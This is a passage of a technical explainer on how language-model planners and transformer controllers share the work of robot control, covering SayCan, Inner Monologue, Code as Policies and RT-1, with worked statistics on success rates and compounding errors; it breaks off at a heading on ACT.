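# Language models as robot planners and transformers as robot controllers: how embodied AI divides the work

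## Background: how a robot is controlled and why the work is layered

Embodied AI deals with machines that act in the physical world, mostly robots that walk, drive or handle objects. Since 2022, many of these robots have run on two learned models. The planner, a language model that often also takes images, picks the next step of a task, such as "pick up the cup". The controller, a neural network trained on robot movement, turns that instruction (the subtask command) and the latest camera images into motion. Researchers call the pair a hierarchical system. They call any rule that maps observations to actions a policy, and a controller that receives the whole task at once, with no planner above it, a flat policy.

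The work is divided this way largely because a model large enough to plan well is usually too slow to steer a moving arm, and because the recordings used to teach a robot to move are scarce and mostly short.

### The control loop and its speeds

A robot works in a repeating cycle. Its sensors measure its body and surroundings, software chooses an action, and motors carry it out. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in its place. If the gripper closes and misses the cup, the estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for that cup, or the arm may have moved too late. Only a new observation can show that the cup is still on the table.

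The scene also keeps changing while the software computes. A hand moving at 20 centimetres a second covers 40 centimetres during a two-second computation, so a slow model can issue an action that no longer fits the scene. Robots therefore run several loops at different speeds, one inside another.

*Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026) describes Apple's humanoid system HALO, a clear example of layered control. Its planner runs once every two seconds and names one skill and one object. A second network, running about three times a second, turns that command and a camera image into a plan for the next five seconds of whole-body motion. The robot executes only the beginning of each plan before a newer one replaces it. A third network, the tracker, runs 50 times a second and follows the plan while using depth images to keep the robot's balance and contacts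 right. Below the tracker is conventional joint control. The second and third networks together do the controller's work.

Tabletop robot arms follow the same pattern. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), the learned policy for a Franka arm makes about 10 decisions a second, and a force-limiting controller below it runs about 1,000 times a second. The Franka set-up in *SAIL* (2025) schedules motion 100 times a second and sends torque commands 500 times a second.

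| Layer | What it outputs | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The next step, usually in words | Once every two seconds or slower |
| Controller | Target positions for the next moments | About 3 to 50 times a second |
| Joint servo | Motor torques | Hundreds of times a second or more |

### What an action is

In this literature, an action is usually a target position, given either as a pose for the gripper (three numbers for place, three or more for orientation, and one for how far the fingers open) or as an angle for each joint of the arm. Either form can be absolute or a change from the current position. If the gripper is at 0.10 metres along an axis, "go to 0.12" and "move by +0.02" specify the same target.

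The choice still affects learning. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, trained more than 500 models and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots. Predicting changes consistently worked better than predicting absolute targets. For one type of policy on a single arm, using gripper poses, the average progress score was 69.0 with absolute targets and 89.6 with changes. Joint angles worked better than gripper poses with plenty of data and training, but gripper poses worked better when a policy had to transfer to a different robot.

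Conventional software then has to reach the target. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, give the standard rule for this joint servo:

torque = P × (target angle − actual angle) + D × (target speed − actual speed) + gravity compensation

The joint behaves like a spring with a damper, pulled towards the target. P sets the stiffness of the spring and D sets the strength of the damping. These settings change how easily a policy learns. In their experiments, policies that copy demonstrations did best with soft springs and heavy damping. A lower layer converts torque into the electrical current that drives the motor, as *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes for a Franka arm. According to Feng and colleagues, manipulation policies rarely learn torques directly because doing so takes too much data. "Low-level"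 in work on hierarchical robots therefore refers to the learned controller, not to motor currents.

### Tokens, transformers and models that take images

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as words or parts of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a transformer, a network design that Google introduced in 2017. The transformer's central operation, attention, computes a weight for every position a token may draw on, then adds the weighted mix of those positions' vectors to the token's own. In "pick up the cup and wash it", the vector for "it" can take in information from "cup". After many such layers, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

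Planners are slow because a 100-token answer takes about 100 runs of the network, and a model that reasons at length before it answers needs many more.

Language models learn by predicting the next token in large collections of text. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, puts the training set of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 300 billion tokens. A vision-language model also takes images as input. An encoder network cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, and the transformer processes these vectors in one sequence with the text vectors.

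The vectors in this machinery can represent joint angles as well as words or pictures, and the output can be a movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model trained further to output robot actions. Only some knowledge from the web carries over to the robot. Gao and colleagues point out that recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it.

### Learning from demonstrations

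Most controllers learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, which is called teleoperation, while a computer records the images and movements. For *SAIL*, an operator held a virtual-reality controller whose motion moved the gripper's target. The system recorded the commanded and reached positions 20 times a second, and the researchers collected 50 demonstrations for each task. Google collected far more for its early robot models. According to Lee, it recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations on 13 robots over 17 months.

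The simplest way to use such recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to give high probability to what the person did. For an observation history *h*, a goal *g* and a demonstrated action *a*, training minimises the average of −log π(*a* | *h*, *g*), where π is the probability that the policy assigns to the action. Many policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. The demonstrations cover only situations that a competent person reached, so a small error can put the robot in one that no demonstration contains. This problem affected the first transformer controllers even within single movements.

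Human time limits the supply of robot training data. An hour of teleoperated recordings takes at least an hour of somebody's work, as Hu and colleagues at Apple note. They instead generated about 300 hours of motion in simulation, in 48 hours on 250 graphics processors, though a person still had to write the prompts and key poses for each new skill. Text is more abundant because people produce it for other reasons. A hierarchical system uses both kinds of data. Its planner learns what to do largely from the web, and its controller needs demonstrations only of short pieces of a task.

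### Older forms of the same idea

Splitting robot work into levels long predates language models. In the planning tradition that began with the program STRIPS in the early 1970s, an engineer describes in symbols what must be true before the robot can use each skill and what will be true afterwards. If the robot has to fetch a box from another room, a search program looks for a chain of skills in which each one makes the next possible. These plans are easy to inspect, but somebody has to write the symbols by hand and connect them to the sensor readings. In 2022 the system SayCan replaced the search program with a language model that chose from a fixed list of skills.

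Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the idea a mathematical form within reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. They defined an option as three things:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

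Their example is opening a door. The option can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. They also allowed stopping rules that depend on everything that has happened since the option began, because a rule based on the current state alone cannot impose a time limit.

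*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes current systems in these terms. The controller is the policy inside the option, and the planner chooses among options by writing a command. A termination rule determines when the controller stops and the planner runs again. The rule may use a timer or a success detector, which is a model that checks whether the controller carried out the last command.

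Their control loop has no counterpart to the initiation set, so the planner can issue any sentence at any moment, even one the controller cannot carry out from the robot's current state.

### Reading a success rate

A success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task, judged by a criterion the testers set beforehand. In a small test in the Google DeepMind study, a real two-armed robot had to put fruit on plates of matching colour. The best hierarchical system placed 12 of 15 pieces correctly, a simpler one placed 9, and the flat policy placed 3.

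Twelve out of 15 is 80%, but another 15 attempts would probably give a different figure. The standard error measures that spread. For a success rate *p* over *n* independent trials it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/15), or about 10 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either way runs from about 60% to 100%. The lead over the flat policy is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The lead over the simpler hierarchy is only 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be chance.

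Even this somewhat understates the uncertainty, because the 15 pieces came from five runs of three, and a knocked plate or a bad camera angle can spoil a whole run. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, points out that jobs within one run depend on each other, so analysts should treat the run as the unit or correct for the dependence. If the three pieces in each run always succeeded or failed together, the fruit test would amount to five trials, with a standard error of 18 points.

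The simple formula also fails at the extremes. Ten successes in ten trials give a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain. The Wilson interval, a better formula for small samples, puts the true rate between 72% and 100% in that case (*LLMs as MDP Designers*, 2026). *RoboLab* (2026) estimates that near a success rate of 50%, the uncertainty is about 30 percentage points either way with ten trials and about 10 with 100 trials. This is why *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the number of trials along with the percentage.

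### The arithmetic of chained steps

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time if each step has a 95% chance of success, and about 35% of the time if each has a 90% chance.

Retrying recovers most of the loss if the robot notices its failures. With up to *k* attempts and a perfect check after each one, a step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. One retry raises the success rate of a step from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing ten steps to about 90%. This is the strongest argument for a planner that observes the results of its commands.

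Real checks make mistakes, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, work out the cost. Let α be the probability that the check gives the right verdict. A retry then happens with probability *r* = *p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)α, which covers both successes that the check rejects and failures that it catches. A step counts as done only if an attempt succeeds and the check confirms it, so its probability is *p*α(1 − *r*^*k*)/(1 − *r*). For ten steps and one retry the formula gives these figures:

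| Success per attempt | No check | Perfect check | Check right 90% of the time | Check right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 98% | 77% | 51% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 64% | 38% |

When a robot succeeds on 95% of its attempts, a check that is right 80% of the time makes it perform worse, because the check rejects many successful attempts and accepts some failed ones.

All these figures assume that steps are independent, that failures are recoverable, and that each retry is a fresh draw. A dropped glass can't be retried, and retries are often not fresh draws. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) gives a proof for a simple case in which each step has two possible strategies and only one works. A policy whose input does not register the failure makes the same choice on every retry. If its first choice is right 90% of the time, its chance of completing ten steps can never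 exceed 35%, however many retries the robot gets. Wang and colleagues argue that a good system does better than independent draws because it can diagnose the failure and change its approach, for example by moving the robot before the next grasp, though this depends on the diagnosis being right.

Measured success rates on multi-step tasks have been both above and below the rate predicted by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports on 20 household tasks, using a controller that succeeds on 80% of single steps. Multiplying the step rates predicts 49.6% success on the shorter tasks and 25.0% on the longer ones. The baseline system succeeded on only 23.1% and 11.4%. The full system reached 53.8% and 34.3%, but on 65 and 35 trials, so its lead over the prediction is within about one standard error.

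HALO shows that the success of one step can depend on how the previous step ended. In simulation, the robot got through a half-open door in 91% of trials and walked to a named object in 98%. If the two steps were independent, it would complete both in sequence about 89% of the time, but it did so only 71% of the time. The robot often came through the door with the object out of view, so the walking skill started without a target. Hu and colleagues at Apple propose adding basic recovery behaviours, such as turning on the spot to search.

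## 2022: language models choose from a fixed list of robot skills

Ichter and Hausman (2022), in *Towards Helpful Robots*, wrote that robots of the time could carry out only very short commands, such as "Pick up an apple", and could not handle a request for a healthy snack after a workout. Language models could describe how to do almost any household task, but they had no camera, no arm and no information about what a particular robot could do. Four research papers from 2022 described ways to combine language models with robots.

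### Plans that read well but do not run

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tested how well a language model can write household plans without any robot training. They used VirtualHome, a simulated home where a character acts by running programs built from 42 basic actions, such as "walk" and "open". The prompt contained one worked example and the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", and the model wrote the steps.

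The researchers scored plans for 88 tasks in two ways. Executability is the share of plans that the simulator can parse and run without breaking its rules, such as having to open the fridge before taking out the milk. Correctness is how often human raters agreed that the steps would complete the task.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 78% on correctness, compared with 70% for plans that people had written for the same tasks using only VirtualHome's actions. But the simulator could run only 8% of GPT-3's plans. Some steps used actions that VirtualHome lacks, such as "microwave the chocolate milk", and others used the wrong verb, such as "open TV" instead of "switch on TV". The simulator could run 39% of the plans from the much smaller GPT-2, but mostly because GPT-2 copied the worked example and ignored the task, so a high score on this measure alone is weak evidence of good planning.

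Their remedy was to translate each step into an allowed action while the model was still writing the plan:

1. The researchers listed every action that VirtualHome permits with every permitted object, 47,522 steps in all.
2. The planner proposes several wordings of the next step.
3. A second, smaller language model turns each proposal and each allowed step into a vector, and software measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction.
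4. The software adds a bonus for proposals that the planner itself rates as likely, and picks the allowed step with the highest total.
5. It writes that allowed step into the prompt in place of the planner's own wording, so the planner continues from something the simulator can run.

If even the best match scores too low, the plan ends there. The method also uses the known task most similar to the new one as its worked example, instead of the same example every time.

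| Source of the plan | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, own wording | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, mapped to allowed steps | 73% | 66% |
| Codex (OpenAI's code model), own wording | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, mapped to allowed steps | 79% | 55% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

Mapping lowered each model's correctness by 10 to 12 points. The standard errors are between 5 and 8 points, so neither drop is conclusive alone, but the researchers found specific causes in the plans. The mapping handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly, because no single allowed action covers them. Other plans stopped early because VirtualHome had no action close enough to the one the task needed. Part of the loss therefore comes from the simulator's small vocabulary, which also limited the human plans.

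A more basic limitation is that the planner never observes the home, so it can choose a step that is on the allowed list but that the character can't do at that moment. The researchers also assumed that some controller could carry out a step like "grab cup".

### SayCan: usefulness multiplied by feasibility

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented Google's SayCan, which added the missing information about the present situation. Researchers call this grounding, which means tying a model's words to what a particular robot can do in a particular place. SayCan's language model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, only scores the entries on a fixed list of skills instead of writing freely.

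Each skill has a controller, a short description such as "pick up the sponge", and a function that estimates the chance that the skill will succeed from the current state. The authors call that estimate an affordance, a term from psychology for what an environment lets someone do. The system then works in a loop:

1. The software puts the user's instruction into a prompt after 17 worked examples.
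2. The language model computes, for every skill, the probability that its description comes next in the text.
3. The affordance function estimates, for every skill, the chance of success.
4. The software multiplies the two numbers, and the robot runs the skill with the highest product.
5. The software adds that skill's description to the prompt and returns to step 2, until the winning entry is "done".

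In symbols, the robot runs the skill π that maximises

p(ℓ_π | *i*) × p(c_π | *s*, ℓ_π)

where *i* is the instruction with the steps chosen so far, *s* is the current state, ℓ_π is the description of skill π, and c_π is the event that the skill succeeds. The product rests on a simple assumption: a skill advances the task only if it is the right skill and it works.

Suppose a user has spilled a drink and asks for help, and the robot is in an empty part of the kitchen. The numbers below are invented, except for SayCan's own settings of 1.0 for putting an object down and 0.1 for "done".

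| Skill | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | **0.27** |
| put down the sponge | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| done | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With the language model's scores alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying those scores by the affordances makes it find a sponge first. Once the sponge is in view, the affordance of picking it up might rise to 0.80, and the robot would choose that skill next.

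The affordance comes from reinforcement learning. If a policy earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, its expected reward is its probability of success. A network called a value function learns to predict that probability from camera images. It acts as a graded version of what Sutton and colleagues call an initiation set, giving the degree to which a skill may start in each state.

The real system followed the formula only loosely. In the main test, only "pick up" had a learned value function. The affordance score for going somewhere depended on distance, and putting an object down always scored 1.0, because the team found that the language model already predicted that placing follows picking. The arm picked up objects using a policy that copied demonstrations, but the value function came from a different policy trained by reinforcement learning, mostly in simulation, so the system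 estimated one policy's chance of success and ran another. The language model's score is also only a rough measure of usefulness, because it is the probability of a piece of text. Ahn and colleagues note that a mismatch between "a" and "an" could affect the scores.

### Correct plans and completed tasks

The team proposed 551 skills but tested SayCan with those that worked best, which were picking up, going to a place and putting down. They gave a wheeled robot with one arm 101 instructions involving 15 objects and five locations, first in a mock kitchen where it had learned its skills and then in a real office kitchen. Three people judged whether the chosen sequence of skills was right, regardless of how the robot carried it out, and separately whether the robot completed the task. Two of the three had to agree.

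| Instructions | Mock kitchen: plan correct | Mock kitchen: completed | Real kitchen: plan correct | Real kitchen: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill (15) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out by the user (15) | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Many steps (15) | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
| All 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

Removing either the language model or the affordances made the system worse. Without the affordances, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. On the 11 instructions that depended most on where the robot was and what it held, the share fell from 64% to 18%. When the researchers removed the language model planner and gave the whole instruction to the controller, a setup now called a flat policy, the robot completed none of the 101 tasks.

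The gap between the two rates measures how often the controller failed to carry out a correct plan. If every completed task also had a correct plan, the robot finished about 88% of its correctly planned tasks in the mock kitchen and about 74% in the real one. The planning rate was three points lower in the real kitchen, a difference well within chance. The completion rate was 14 points lower, about twice the standard error of the difference. The contrast is clearest for tasks where users spelled out the steps. The robot planned 14 of 15 correctly in both kitchens, but completed 13 in the mock kitchen and 7 in the real one.

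These figures overstate how well the controller worked, because the team had left out skills that were too unreliable to chain, such as opening drawers. In a separate test of 21 runs with drawer skills, every plan was correct but the robot completed only a third of the tasks. It never put both a Coke and a Pepsi into the drawer. It usually failed to open the drawer far enough or to close it completely.

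The loop also could not detect such failures, because after each skill the software added only the skill's name to the prompt, not its result. If the gripper missed the sponge, the prompt still contained "pick up the sponge", so the likely next step was to bring it to the user, and the affordance of driving there remained high. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that SayCan could not easily react when a skill failed despite a high score.

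### Inner Monologue: reporting results back in words

In a review of its work that year, Google Research conceded that combining a language model with an affordance model does not guarantee that the robot will finish the task. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) kept SayCan's planner and skills and added feedback from the environment. After each skill, software appends a short note to the prompt, such as "success: no" or a list of the objects in view. The worked examples in the prompt include failed grasps followed by second attempts, so the language model tends to retry after a failure without further training.

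The notes came from a success detector that judged the last skill, an object recogniser that listed what was visible, and in some tests a person who answered the planner's questions or changed the goal halfway through. In one tabletop test the planner had to put any two blocks in a purple bowl, but one of the blocks was too heavy to lift, so repeating the same pick would have failed every time. After a hint about the weight, the planner proposed finding a lighter block and completed the task.

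The kitchen's success detector, a forerunner of the much larger models that do this job in 2026, used two networks. The first compared camera images from before and after the skill and estimated whether the robot had carried out the command. The second used the same images to pick, from all the skills, the one that best explained the change. The detector reported success only if the first network's estimate was high enough and the second network picked the skill the planner had requested. This reduced false reports of success, which are more harmful than false reports of failure because they leave the planner with wrong information about the world, while a false report of failure causes only one needless retry.

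The researchers ran 120 trials in the kitchen. In some of them a person deliberately interfered so that a skill would fail.

| Task type | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No interference* | | | |
| Picking up objects | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Fetching and carrying | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Drawers | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| *With interference* | | | |
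| Picking up objects | 13% | 25% | 33% |
| Fetching and carrying | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Drawers | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| **All trials** | **31%** | **49%** | **60%** |

SayCan almost always failed under interference, as expected from its design. Each cell covers only a few trials, so the overall rates are more reliable. If the 120 trials were split equally among the three systems, the full system's lead over SayCan is nearly three times its standard error.

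However, a person supplied the object lists in the kitchen. The middle column shows the robot's results with automatic feedback alone, and its lead of 18 points is less than two standard errors. To see how far software could replace the person, the researchers tested two off-the-shelf object detectors on ten recorded episodes. The better one missed 28% of the objects.

A second test, on a real tabletop, used automatic feedback throughout, with artificial errors added to the arm's aim. In one task, the robot had to finish stacking three blocks. Two were already stacked, and the upper one hid the lower one from the camera. A planner that received the scene only once, at the start, had no information about the hidden block and succeeded in two of ten runs (20%). Either kind of feedback alone raised the success rate to 40%, and both together raised it to 100%. On a sorting task, using both kinds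 raised it from 20% to 80%.

Feedback could not make up for a weak controller. In simulation, again with added errors, the best feedback raised success at stacking all the blocks from 4% with an object list alone to 26%, and at putting blocks into matching bowls from 56% to 82%. Knocking over a tower undoes earlier steps, and the planner had at most 15 steps to finish. The planner also sometimes failed to act on feedback or generated instructions for objects that were not there.

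### Code as Policies: the model writes a program

SayCan and Inner Monologue could choose only from skills prepared in advance. They would fail at a request to move a can "a bit to the right" unless they had a skill for exactly that. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had the language model write a Python program that combined smaller functions. These included perception functions, which return an object's position or whether it is in view, and control functions, which move the gripper or pick up an object and place it somewhere.

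The prompt names the available functions and gives a few instructions with the code that carries them out. The model, a version of OpenAI's Codex, then completes the code for a new instruction. If its program calls a function that does not exist, the system asks the model to write that function too, and repeats this until nothing is missing. Before running the result, the software checks it for a few forbidden operations, such as importing outside code. A program in this style, with invented function names, might look like this:

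```python
# move the can a little to the right
while not is_held("can"):
    pick_up("can")
x, y = get_position("can")
put_down_at(x + 0.10, y)
```

The second and third lines repeat the grasp until the robot holds the can, which is the check and retry that SayCan lacked. In the last line, the model itself chose 10 centimetres for "a little".

Every line can also go wrong. If the camera loses sight of the can between the gripper's fingers, `is_held` may keep returning "no", and the program doesn't limit the number of attempts. If the detector misplaces the can, `pick_up` may miss in the same way each time. "Right" means a larger *x* only if the robot's axes run that way, and Liang and colleagues' example programs use *x* in one set-up and *y* in another. If `put_down_at` expects a single point instead of two numbers, the program crashes with the can in the air. The program also never checks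 whether something already stands on the new spot.

Liang and colleagues reported failures in which the model left out arguments or treated variables as the wrong type. Many failures on real robots came from inaccurate detections, and one detector found toy blocks more reliably when prompted with "square" than with "block". They tried having a language model repair faulty code, but left this step out because the repairs were inconsistent and sometimes changed what the program did. They also assumed that every instruction was possible, and could not tell before running a program whether it was correct.

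The measured results come from 50 trials per task on a simulated table with coloured blocks and bowls. On multi-step tasks with unfamiliar colours and positions, and kinds of instruction that had not appeared in the prompt, the programs succeeded in 80% of trials. A language model planning in plain words succeeded in 64%. CLIPort, a controller trained on 30,000 demonstrations, succeeded in none, although the simulator signalled when it should stop. On tasks that needed geometry, such as placing the blocks in a line, the programs succeeded in 62% of trials, and the researchers considered the plain-language planner unable to attempt them.

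Writing code helped most with arithmetic. In a separate set of 51 questions about positions, answers computed by code were right 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a model that reasoned step by step in words. But when the task was to put blocks in bowls of a different colour, the plain-language planner succeeded in 92% of trials and the programs in 60%.

In that simulation, a scripted detector supplied the objects' positions and a ready-made function did the picking and placing, which are the parts where real robots went wrong. The team also showed real robots drawing shapes, sorting toys and carrying objects around a kitchen, but did not score these demonstrations. Later systems, surveyed in *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), write, run and monitor the code in one loop. According to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), physical grounding is still the central bottleneck for code that controls robots,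 because code is exact and runs in discrete steps, while contact with real objects is continuous and partly random.

### The view at the end of 2022

SayCan, Inner Monologue and Code as Policies are all hierarchical systems, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. The researchers who developed them all thought the main limit was the level below the planner. Ahn and colleagues called the range and capabilities of SayCan's skills the system's "primary bottleneck". Huang, Xia and colleagues, who developed Inner Monologue, argued that a robot could not do more than its controllers allowed, however well the language model reasoned. Liang and colleagues wrote that Code as Policies was limited by the functions available for perception and control.

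SayCan's results only partly support this view. In the mock kitchen, wrong plans lowered the success rate by 16 points and failed execution by another 10. In the real kitchen, the losses were 19 and 21 points. The language model caused 65% of the planning errors, for example by choosing "done" after bringing one of two objects, and wrong affordances caused the rest. A better language model also helped. When FLAN, another Google model, replaced PaLM, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 70% and completed tasks from 74% to 61%.

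The stronger reason to blame the skills is that the main test covered only three kinds that already worked, and performance dropped sharply when the team added drawers. Language models were also improving through work unrelated to robots, and the team could swap in a new one without retraining the controller, whereas the 68,000 demonstrations behind SayCan's learned skills had taken 11 months to collect with ten robots. In December, *RT-1* (Gopalakrishnan and Rao, 2022) named the shortage of large and varied robot data as one reason why robotics lagged behind other fields. For RT-1, Google trained a single transformer controller on a larger collection and also ran it under SayCan.

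## 2022–2023: transformers learn to turn camera images into arm movements

Google built RT-1 (Robotics Transformer 1) to improve the control layer, which had limited SayCan. RT-1 is a single controller that takes an instruction in words and moves both the arm and the wheeled base of the kitchen robot. Two other controllers from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, were designed instead to copy delicate movements from a few dozen or a few hundred demonstrations.

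### How RT-1 works

About three times a second, RT-1 receives the instruction and the six latest camera images and outputs one action. Gopalakrishnan and Rao describe four stages:

1. A pretrained language network turns the instruction into a vector.
2. An image network, pretrained on labelled photographs, processes each image. The instruction vector scales and shifts the features inside this network, so the instruction affects what the network extracts from the picture. The result is 81 tokens per image.
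3. A small attention module condenses the 81 tokens to 8.
4. A transformer with eight layers takes the 48 tokens from all six images and outputs eleven values. Seven set the arm and gripper, three set the base, and one chooses between moving the arm, moving the base and ending the attempt.

The last value gives RT-1 its own termination rule. The robot stops when the network outputs "terminate" or when a time limit runs out.

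RT-1 does not output a continuous number for, say, sideways movement. It divides the permitted range into 256 equal bins and assigns a probability to each. For a value *a* between a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *h*, the bin number is

bin = ⌊256 × (*a* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and *h* itself goes into the last bin, number 255. Suppose the range runs from −5 to +5 centimetres, 10 centimetres in all. Each bin is then about 0.4 millimetres wide. A movement of +2 centimetres gives 256 × 0.7 = 179.2, so it falls in bin 179, and the middle of that bin is 2.01 centimetres. Rounding costs at most half a bin, or 0.2 millimetres.

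Binning makes the output a choice from a fixed list, as in a language model. It also lets the network give high probability to two separate movements, which a single bell curve can't do. When the team replaced the bins with a bell curve, success on instructions from the training data fell from 97% to 68%, and success with distracting objects present fell from 83% to 37%.

RT-1 picks each of the eleven values independently, so it can combine them in ways nobody demonstrated. If half the demonstrators moved left and forward and the other half right and back, RT-1 could move left and back. The team tried producing the values one after another, each depending on the ones before, but this more than doubled the computing time and brought no overall gain.

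The need for speed limited RT-1's whole design. People took two to four seconds to carry out such instructions, and the team wanted the robot not to be much slower, which left less than 100 milliseconds for each run of the network. The full version of Gato, a transformer that DeepMind had published earlier in 2022, has 1.2 billion parameters and took 1.9 seconds per run on the robot. RT-1 has 35 million parameters and takes 15 milliseconds.

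### What RT-1 could do

RT-1 learned from 130,000 demonstrations, which took 17 months to record and cover 744 instructions. The instructions are combinations of verbs and objects, and 337 of them have the form "move X near Y", so they involve far fewer than 744 kinds of movement.

The team trained three other controllers on the same data: a version of Gato shrunk to RT-1's size, the BC-Z network that SayCan had used, and a larger BC-Z. It then ran four tests. The "seen" test used instructions from the training data but put the objects in new positions. The "unseen" test used instructions that combined familiar verbs and objects in new ways. Of the other two, one added distracting objects and the other changed the kitchen and the counter surface.

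| Controller | Seen instructions | Unseen instructions | Distracting objects | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 97% | 76% | 83% | 59% |
| Gato (shrunk) | 65% | 52% | 43% | 35% |
| BC-Z | 72% | 19% | 47% | 41% |
| BC-Z, larger | 56% | 43% | 23% | 35% |

The first column is based on more than 200 tasks, and RT-1's lead there is secure. The other three are based on 21, 30 and 22 tasks. RT-1 leads the next best controller by about three standard errors with distracting objects, but by only 1.7 on unseen instructions and 1.2 on new backgrounds.

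Variety in the data mattered more than volume. When the team removed the quarter of the instructions with the fewest demonstrations, which left 97% of the recordings, the average over the three harder tests fell from 73% to 54%. Keeping every instruction but cutting about half the recordings lowered the average by a similar amount, to 50%.

### RT-1 under SayCan's planner

Gopalakrishnan and Rao also ran RT-1, Gato and BC-Z in turn as SayCan's controller. The 15 test instructions, which included "How would you throw away all the items on the table?", took an average of 9.6 steps, about 2.4 of which involved handling an object. The same planner produced correct plans for 13 of the 15 instructions with every controller, so the differences in the table come from the controllers.

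| Controller | Plan correct, each kitchen | Completed, first kitchen | Completed, second kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 87% | 33% | 0% |
| BC-Z | 87% | 53% | 13% |
| RT-1 | 87% | 67% | 67% |

Google had modelled its training kitchen on the first of these two office kitchens. RT-1 completed ten tasks in that kitchen and BC-Z eight, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the unfamiliar second kitchen, RT-1 again completed ten but BC-Z only two, a gap of about three and a half standard errors. With the same planner, the success rate in the second kitchen was 67%, 13% or zero, depending on which network moved the arm.

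Failures compound when a task chains several steps together. If every completed task had a correct plan and driving never failed, RT-1 finished 10 of 13 correctly planned tasks, which implies that each handling step worked about 90% of the time. For BC-Z in the second kitchen, the implied figure is about 46%, so it would rarely finish a task with two or three handling steps.

The planner still limited overall success, since two of the 15 plans were wrong regardless of the controller. The experiment also did not test recovery from failed steps, because SayCan's planner received no report of them. The team demonstrated RT-1 carrying out plans of up to 50 steps in the second kitchen, but gave no success rate.

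### Why small errors add up

RT-1 makes about three decisions a second, but delicate work benefits from a faster rate. When Zhao, Kumar and their co-workers asked six people to thread a cable tie and separate two cups by remote control, the work took 62% longer at 5 commands a second than at 50. However, imitation learning gets less reliable as the number of decisions grows, and a controller running at 50 decisions a second makes 500 in ten seconds.

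Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy departs from the demonstrator's choice, measured in situations the demonstrator reached. Let *T* be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The total cost *J* of the learned policy π then satisfies

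*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

where π\* is the demonstrator. If mistakes had no consequences for later steps, the extra term would be only *T*ε. The second *T* appears because ε gives no assurance once a mistake has taken the robot outside the demonstrations, so the policy may be wrong at every remaining step.

With a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step (ε) and 500 steps (*T*), a run would contain half a mistake on average if mistakes didn't affect later steps. If no mistake can be corrected, 39% of runs go wrong at some point, and the average run contains about 107 wrong steps. Real tasks usually lie between these cases, since an arm that is slightly off course can often still reach the cup.

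Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learned policy runs, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data. If the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, the extra error grows only in proportion to *T*. This is awkward for robot arms because somebody has to supply the right movement for a robot they aren't steering.

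### ACT: predicting two seconds of movement at once

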